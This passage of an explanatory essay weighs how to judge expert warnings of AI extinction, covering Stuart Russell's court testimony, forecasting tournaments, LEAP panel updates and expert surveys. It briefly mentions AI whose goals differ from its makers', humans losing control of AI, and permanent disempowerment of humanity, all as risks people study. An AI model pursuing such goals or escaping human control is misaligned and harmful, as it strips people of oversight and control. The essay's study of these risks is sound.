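Russell testified on 4 May, the only expert witness Musk called to address AI technology directly. The news agency AP reported that he listed dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that draw some chatbot users into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very large and growing advantage over the others. eWeek adds that he spoke of cyberattacks, AI whose goals differ from its makers', and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".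 OpenAI's lawyers kept objecting. When Russell predicted further job losses for computer science graduates, they called it speculation, and the judge told Musk's lawyer to move on, according to TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026). Because of the judge's ban, the jury heard Russell's views on control and on the race between companies but not on extinction. The ban covered only Russell's evidence, and Musk had already told the court that AI "could also kill everyone", as NTD reported.

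Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to AP. The fee probably did little to change his opinion, since he had published much the same warning ten years earlier. But each side in a lawsuit looks for an expert who already holds the view it needs, and Musk's lawyers could have found one whether most AI researchers agreed with Russell or hardly any did. His appearance in court is therefore no evidence of what his colleagues think.

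## Checking the speakers' past predictions

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts. But a run of correct predictions shows skill only if the subject is one that people can learn to predict. If enough people guess the results of five coin tosses, someone will probably get all five right by luck. A listener therefore needs to know whether such skill is possible in the speaker's subject before asking how well the speaker has done.

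### When experience improves judgement

In a 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when experts' judgement can be trusted. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting the mistakes of confident professionals. They agreed that experience produces reliable judgement under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what people see now predicts what happens next, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders work under both conditions, but stock pickers and people who forecast distant political events don't, even though they can feel just as confident.

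Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, ran the best-known test of experts on a subject of the irregular kind. Starting in the 1980s, he asked specialists in world politics for the probabilities of events one to five years ahead, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that these specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that just projected past frequencies forward. Tetlock and his co-authors complain that reviewers exaggerated these findings into a claim that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, which the project never showed.

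The same paper reports a longer test. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers. He used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

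On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and everyone else 0.092, which is no real difference. Expertise can therefore help with forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but it helped on only one of the two subjects, and few people would have guessed beforehand which one. The samples were tiny (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and the result also depended partly on luck. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

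The nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of weapons less than the non-specialists did, even though the researchers had also expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they study, because a bigger danger makes their work look more important. This is one small study of one danger, but it is evidence against assuming that people who work full-time on a risk exaggerate it.

People still cite a 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert predictions about AI, but it shouldn't count against experts now. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, more than a third of which put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. They reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

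There is also reason to expect better predictions from AI researchers than from political pundits. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argues that long-run technical progress is often regular even though nobody can foresee individual breakthroughs. It cites fairly steady trends in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and in AI's results up to that time in computer vision and game-playing.

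Of all predictions about AI, forecasts of next year's test scores come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Scores on a benchmark, a standard set of problems that developers use to compare systems, tend to follow a trend, and forecasts can be checked within months. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the results of a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. Forecasters were less accurate on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. They slightly overestimated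 progress on one set of programming tasks.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and OpenAI did raise it. Revenue and public opinion depend on customers, voters and company policy as well as technical progress, and there is less good data to extrapolate from.

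Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their forecasts for 2025 were roughly right about AI's capabilities and too low on revenue. This is modest evidence against the claim that people worried about AI overestimate what it can do.

However, the survey couldn't settle who was right about the longer term. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. One reason is that two forecasters can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ in this way. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades off, and much of their disagreement is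 about how closely benchmarks track progress towards it.

Extinction meets neither condition, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add that good proxies are hard to find. A proxy is an earlier event that would show which forecasters are likely to be right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to find such proxies began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Roughly half were experts on one of these subjects. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

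Superforecasters earned that title in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier series of forecasting tournaments on world events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, intelligence and time spent thinking were both correlated with accuracy, but neither was the dominant factor. It is less clear whether these generalists predict better than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

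By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about what AI systems would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened. The last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
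| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters much more than the experts. Even the experts thought each of these results was less likely than not, and they gave the olympiad gold less than a one-in-eleven chance.

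*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranks the two kinds of forecaster the other way round, saying that experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. It describes two contests, including one that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in 2021. Professional forecasters in that contest predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and they too guessed far too low. However, the quotation it offers as support for the ranking is only about progress being faster than forecasters expected, and doesn't mention experts. The tournament's figures are better evidence, since the two groups answered the same questions at the same time.

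The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they generally expect technology to move fast. The same habit made experts less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real amount was 0.01 million. Specialists differ from subject to subject, so this doesn't prove that the AI experts were merely lucky. But four good results in a fast-moving field could reflect enthusiasm as much as understanding.

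Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual experts and superforecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules. One predicts no change, and the other continues the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule of no change would have missed all four AI results in the table. The fair rule for comparison therefore depends on the subject, and for AI test scores it is the one that continues the trend.

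### What the experts' lead is worth

The ratios in the table are likelihood ratios of a kind. They compare two views of AI progress, the experts' and the superforecasters', by how probable each view made the thing that happened. If the four results were independent, a listener could multiply them:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A listener who began at even odds between the two views would then favour the experts' by about 65 to 1, or 98%.

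But the four results were clearly not independent. The companies that raised scores on MATH used much the same methods to raise them on MMLU, and later to win gold at the olympiad. Suppose all four results depended on a single question, such as whether developers could keep improving language models at the pace of the early 2020s, and were bound to follow if the answer was yes. Then the superforecasters made one mistake, which appears four times in the table, and the evidence is only about as strong as one row, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. (The average probabilities across the four rows were 24.6% and 9.7%, a ratio of 2.5.) A listener who began at even odds would end at roughly 70–80% in the experts' favour.

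The truth probably lies between these two figures, much nearer the lower one. Reading long texts and solving olympiad problems are different enough skills that progress on one didn't guarantee progress on the other. Even so, anybody who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. Similarly, a speaker who cites ten correct predictions of AI breakthroughs may have based them all on one good idea, that bigger models would work better.

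The ratios of 65 and 2.5 compare views about the speed of AI progress, and no row of the table tests the other claims in a warning of extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about AI's long-run threat, but their better forecasts so far do not show that the pessimists are 65 times, or even 2.5 times, as likely to be right about extinction.

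Speed still matters, though. In 2022 the superforecasters said their estimate of the risk would more than quadruple if AGI arrived by 2070. If they now accept that AI is moving faster than they thought, then to be consistent they should worry more than they did, but it doesn't follow that they should adopt the experts' figure.

The institute found no direct link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less alarmed than the least accurate quarter. With only 38 questions, the accuracy scores are noisy, so the institute could have missed a modest link. But the tournament doesn't support claims that the best forecasters are unworried about AI or that they are terrified.

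Waiting longer will help less than one might hope. Suppose that one speaker puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the first speaker had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The ratio is

0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91

A listener who trusted the two speakers equally at the start should now, after ten years of evidence, give the pessimist a 48% chance of having been the better judge, down from 50%.

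Very small probabilities pose a further problem. Tetlock's forecasters in 1988 and 1997 had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, which hid any difference between one chance in a thousand and one in thirty. Later studies use finer scales, but people may have no real sense of probabilities this small. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events from people, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

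### Who has changed their mind

A track record also includes what a speaker did after being wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute now follows this through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of leading experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI.

The panel's experts have continued to underestimate test scores. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The experts'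 prediction was still off by about five years, but a test with so few problems is weak evidence of how well they forecast.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI will be by 2040, a question it had first asked nine months earlier. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, in which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the average answers of people who took part both times.

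| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

On average, the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between the two groups. Their most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by that much, and the other 74% changed it by one level at most.

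The superforecasters changed their minds, and readiness to revise is probably a good sign in a speaker. But people who were nearly right to begin with have less to revise, so a large revision partly reflects an earlier mistake. A higher number on Silver's scale also doesn't mean more danger. Most of the experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

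The superforecasters now predict faster progress than the experts on some questions. One question was about the longest software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured in hours of a human expert's time by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected the record, then an hour and a half, to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes.

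The panel also forecast AGI. For this purpose, the institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to have arrived by 2030, while the experts had given 9%. The definitions differ, so the two sets of forecasts can't be compared exactly. But a listener who learned from the tournament that superforecasters are slow to anticipate advances in AI would now be relying on old information.

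The AGI question is also about what the panel will believe, and the panel can be wrong. Similar wording caused problems when LEAP began, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report after readers pointed out the error.

### Weighting speakers by their results

If past accuracy matters, it seems natural to give more weight to people who have been more accurate. The best-known way to do this is performance weighting, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for technical risks such as nuclear plant accidents. Cooke's method starts with questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Each expert answers each question with a range, such as one that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

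The analyst then scores each expert's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth four times out of ten, rather than nine, is badly overconfident. The analyst also scores how informative the ranges are, because a range can contain the truth just by being very wide. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight.

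With invented numbers, suppose that a researcher scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.2 for informativeness, while a non-profit's director gives narrower ranges that miss more often, and scores 0.1 and 2.0. The products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the researcher gets three-quarters of the weight. If the researcher gives a 20% chance that AI will pass a certain test next year and the director gives 60%, the weighted forecast is

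0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%

A plain average would have been 40%. The director's predictions were more precise, but that did not make up for how often they were wrong. If the scores had been reversed, the researcher's view would have received less weight, regardless of their academic standing.

Cooke's method works if the practice questions resemble the real one. An engineer who knows how often one kind of valve fails can probably judge another kind. There are few such practice questions for the arrival of AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. They also show that forecasts are unsteady. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13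 years closer, to 2047. An analyst who scored those researchers on their answers to the first survey would have been scoring an opinion that many of them soon changed.

Practice questions for extinction would have to be about things like test scores and hydrogen prices. In the tournament, accuracy on such questions had no detectable relationship to views on extinction. The groups were also nearly equally accurate, so weights based on these questions would be nearly equal, and the result would be close to a plain average, though it would look more scientific.

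Weighting experts by their past results can also do harm if the experts start weighting one another that way. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang built a computer model in which a community of scientists tries to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and updates an estimate, some more carelessly than others. They can all see how accurate their colleagues' past predictions have been, which is far more than any real listener can see. In one version, the scientists rank each other by track record but form their opinions alone. In the other, they also adopt, to varying degrees, the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records.

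In Huang's model, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate and worse at recognising the real experts. Huang explains that the community settled too early on the opinions of a few people, some of whom had merely started well. The model concerns a coin, which is much simpler than AI, and it leaves out most of what scientists do, such as arguing and inventing new hypotheses. But if many AI researchers take their view of the danger from the same two or three celebrated forecasters, views that gained influence through early luck could spread through the field and look like agreement.

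Using the median forecast of a large group avoids some of this trouble, provided that the members think for themselves. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A listener who can consult many people will often do better by using their median than by looking for the person with the best record. With only two speakers to choose between, the listener has to look at each speaker's own predictions.

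### Checking one speaker

Geoffrey Hinton is a good test case because he has made public statements about AI for decades. A listener can start by collecting predictions that have a date and an outcome that his admirers and critics would both recognise. Working through his interviews year by year is better than searching for "Hinton was right" or "Hinton was wrong", which turns up the predictions each side likes to remember.

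In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. By 2021, some programs matched radiologists at reading particular kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed radiologists and went on training them. Hinton was partly right about the technical direction, but a fair judge would call the prediction a miss. If "obvious" means 95%, the prediction's Brier score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Somebody who knew nothing about neural networks, assumed that hospitals change slowly and gave the prediction a 10% chance would have scored 0.01.

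Hinton also believed in neural networks through long periods when most of his colleagues had given up on them. He was right, and that belief matters far more to the history of AI than his remark about radiologists. But it is hard to score because he attached no date or probability to it. The listener can treat it as good evidence of his scientific judgement and leave it out of the tally of forecasts.

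People who reassure the public should face the same check. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that sort of question correctly, so his prediction counts as a miss. LeCun can reply that the chatbots don't really understand tables, and perhaps they don't, but if he meant something that no answer could test, he wasn't making a prediction.

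Both speakers have surely made better predictions than these, so it would be unfair to judge them on these alone. Famous people's wrong predictions circulate widely because they are funny. Huang mentions two other ways a record can mislead. A top scientist may take on only the hardest questions and so look worse than a mediocre one, and experts tend to share their controversial opinions in public because nobody is interested in the ones everybody accepts.

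The listener can then compare each prediction with a simple baseline. For AI's test scores, the baseline is that the trend of the past two or three years continues, and for jobs, laws and institutions, it is that little changes. A speaker who predicted in 2024 that AI would get better at mathematics deserves no credit, because continuing the trend would have led to the same prediction. Listeners may soon be able to use an AI system's forecast as a tougher baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in the summer of 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a large set of short-term questions. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since.

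Most speakers will have too few scorable predictions for a firm verdict. Suppose that a speaker gets four out of five right. A person whose predictions come true only 60% of the time would do that well or better about a third of the time:

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

Getting four out of five predictions right can't distinguish an excellent forecaster from a mediocre one. If all five predictions rested on the same idea, the record is even weaker evidence of skill.

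Many speakers, including heads of non-profits, have never made a dated prediction. That doesn't make them dishonest, but it leaves listeners with no predictions to check. Some groups publish forecasts that outsiders can follow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is one of a series of regular revisions to a forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Outsiders may never see a company face that choice, but they can at least see when the forecast changes and in which direction.

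Finally, the listener should use each past prediction to judge only claims of the same kind. Hinton's mistake about radiologists was mostly about how fast a profession would change, so it is a reason to discount his views on how quickly society will adopt AI. It is almost no reason to discount his views on whether anyone will be able to control a system more intelligent than its makers.

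## Counting how many experts agree

Few speakers have a long record of dated predictions, so a listener may prefer to ask how many other experts share a speaker's view. Etzioni surveyed experts in 2016, but he asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Other researchers have asked directly about the probability of extinction, and the median answers range from 0.38% to 25%. Much of that gap comes from differences in whom they asked and how they put the question.

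### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of these surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. The most general version set no time limit and asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

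The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 54% would produce the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%). A speaker can accurately quote the median to reassure an audience or the mean to alarm it.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, so the 5% figure is out of date. But opinion moved less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents said 10% or more, depending on the version, and in 2024, 51% did across all three versions. The response rate fell to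 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | None | 10% | 18.3% |
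| 59 leaders in existential safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Specialists in AI risk | Late 2025 | More than a million deaths, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | – | 21.5% |

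These figures measure different things. The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential security, and the organisers didn't limit the question to AI, so the 25% also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The tournament's organisers counted only extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Billions of people living permanently under the control of machines would count as a disaster in the first three rows but not in the tournament. This could matter a lot, since one summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

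The last row is the easiest to misuse. It comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. But catastrophes included financial losses of more than $100 billion and comparable damage to things like privacy or democracy. The tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues estimate that its forecasters gave AI a 0.01–0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe of that size by 2030. A speaker can truthfully say that experts see a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but most listeners will picture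 something far worse than what the experts were rating.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked two other versions of its 2023 question. One added a time limit of 100 years, and the median answer among 655 people was 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median among 661 people was 10%, with a mean of 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet people gave higher answers to the narrower question, and in groups this large the gap is unlikely to be chance. The two groups can't both be right, although nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

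Answers about dates are just as unsteady. Respondents in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked the same question about every occupation, gave 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The gap remained in the newer survey, with dates of 2042 and 2098.

Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which the tournament's researchers asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. Some of the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the other graduates. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues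 that someone who really means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Her argument is a reasonable defence of the 5%, but it doesn't settle which format better reflects what people believe.

Some pollsters ask experts to choose a phrase instead of a number. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% called it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 2% could honestly choose "somewhat plausible", because a risk can be major without being likely. A headline such as "two-thirds of AI researchers fear disaster by 2031" could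 therefore mislead readers.

### Who answers

People who already worry about AI are more likely to go to meetings about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The researchers adapted AI Impacts' question, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and gave people ranges to choose from. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers gave 5% in 2023. The change in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but self-selection probably explains much of it.

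The summit's 59 respondents were a selected group: they had chosen to work on existential risk, the organisers had invited them, and they had agreed to let others see their answers. None gave a figure below 5%. Their median of 25% shows what leading people in that community think, and they may have thought about the question more than anybody else. But people join that community because they think the risk is high, so a listener can't use the group's answer to check whether it is.

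Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Some of their specialists volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks in their own speciality, where they might be most worried. For example, a specialist in AI-enabled weapons rated weapons but not privacy.

AI Impacts tried harder to avoid self-selection. It wrote individually to every author it could find, told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and offered $50 to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, received an invitation in 2023, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and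 he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of the risks and of policies to reduce them, and doubted that most respondents were doing any.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not "to the exclusion of all else". She is right that the question is worth asking. Dietterich's complaint about the built-in assumption doesn't apply to the 5% figure, which comes from a question that mentions only "future AI advances". His doubt about how carefully people answer is harder to dismiss. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

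If many sceptics decline as Dietterich did, the published median will be too high. A rough calculation shows by how much. From a tiny informal poll, Grace estimates that at most about 10% of the people who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions. They would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted (10% of 85%). Suppose that all of them would have answered 0%, and that the rest of the non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The true median is then the answer at about the 45th percentile of the published results:

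(50 − 8.5) ÷ 91.5 ≈ 45%

In 2023 the answer at that point was still 5%. The median would fall only if such refusals were much more common than Grace thinks, or if the other people who didn't respond were also less worried than those who did.

Grace has another argument against self-selection. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them little or very little also gave a median of 5%. If people have hardly considered a danger, fear of it is unlikely to be why they take a survey. The argument works, but Dietterich could cite the same result in support of his doubts, because a respondent who had discussed the subject a few times at most counted as much in the 5% as one who had studied it for years.

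### When nobody suggests the answer

A team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and hype about AI (5.1%). Another 4% mentioned keeping AI under control, 2% the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1% the disempowerment of humanity. Even if these three groups and the existential risk group didn't overlap, only about one answer in ten would have related to the dangers in AI Impacts' question.

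Grace points out that the London team's response rate was only 4%, so its sample may be less representative than hers. The two results are also compatible, because a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate. When AI Impacts gave its respondents a list of scenarios in 2024, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals.

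Still, the contrast makes it hard to take the 10% literally. If half of AI researchers firmly believed their field had at least a one-in-ten chance of ending human control of the world, surely more than a few would mention it when asked what worried them most. Many respondents probably have no settled estimate and produce one when a survey asks for it. The London results are good evidence that extinction is seldom researchers' main worry, but they are little help in judging how likely it is. Karanam herself writes that the answers are valuable for reasons other than their power to predict.

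### What a signature shows

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures are clear evidence that some serious AI scientists worried about extinction.

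The statement doesn't show how many experts agree, because nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. AI Impacts found about 20,000 people who had published at six venues in a single year. If only 5% of them agreed, that would still be 1,000 possible signatories. The organisers could have collected a few hundred signatures whether most of the field agreed or hardly any of it did, so the signatures are very weak evidence of what most experts think. The same is true of an open letter from several hundred researchers who think the danger is exaggerated.

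The statement also contains no probability, date or remedy. Governments prepare for nuclear war without thinking it likely, so a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sign as readily as one who puts it at 50%. Signing doesn't commit anyone to a pause in AI research either. People who added their names after publication could see who had already signed, so some may have followed Hinton rather than judging for themselves.

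### Followers and independent minds

Signatories who merely follow Hinton would resemble the followers of Goldman's guru, whose agreement adds no support to what he says. In his reply to Goldman, *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to choose between them, but denies that opinions have to be independent to carry any weight. One possible reason is that experts may be better than a novice at choosing whom to follow.

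Suppose that a listener has no opinion on some claim until a guru asserts it. The guru is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time, so the claim is now 70% likely to be true. Then a researcher says that she follows this guru in everything. If researchers like her are twice as likely to follow a good judge as a poor one, the odds that he is a good judge rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the claim becomes more likely:

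⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 50% ≈ 77%

If she had instead investigated the claim herself and agreed with him, and if she were right 70% of the time on such questions, the probability would have risen to about 84%. Her loyalty is some evidence for the claim, as Coady thinks, but weaker evidence than her own investigation would have been. A further follower who joined because she did adds even less.

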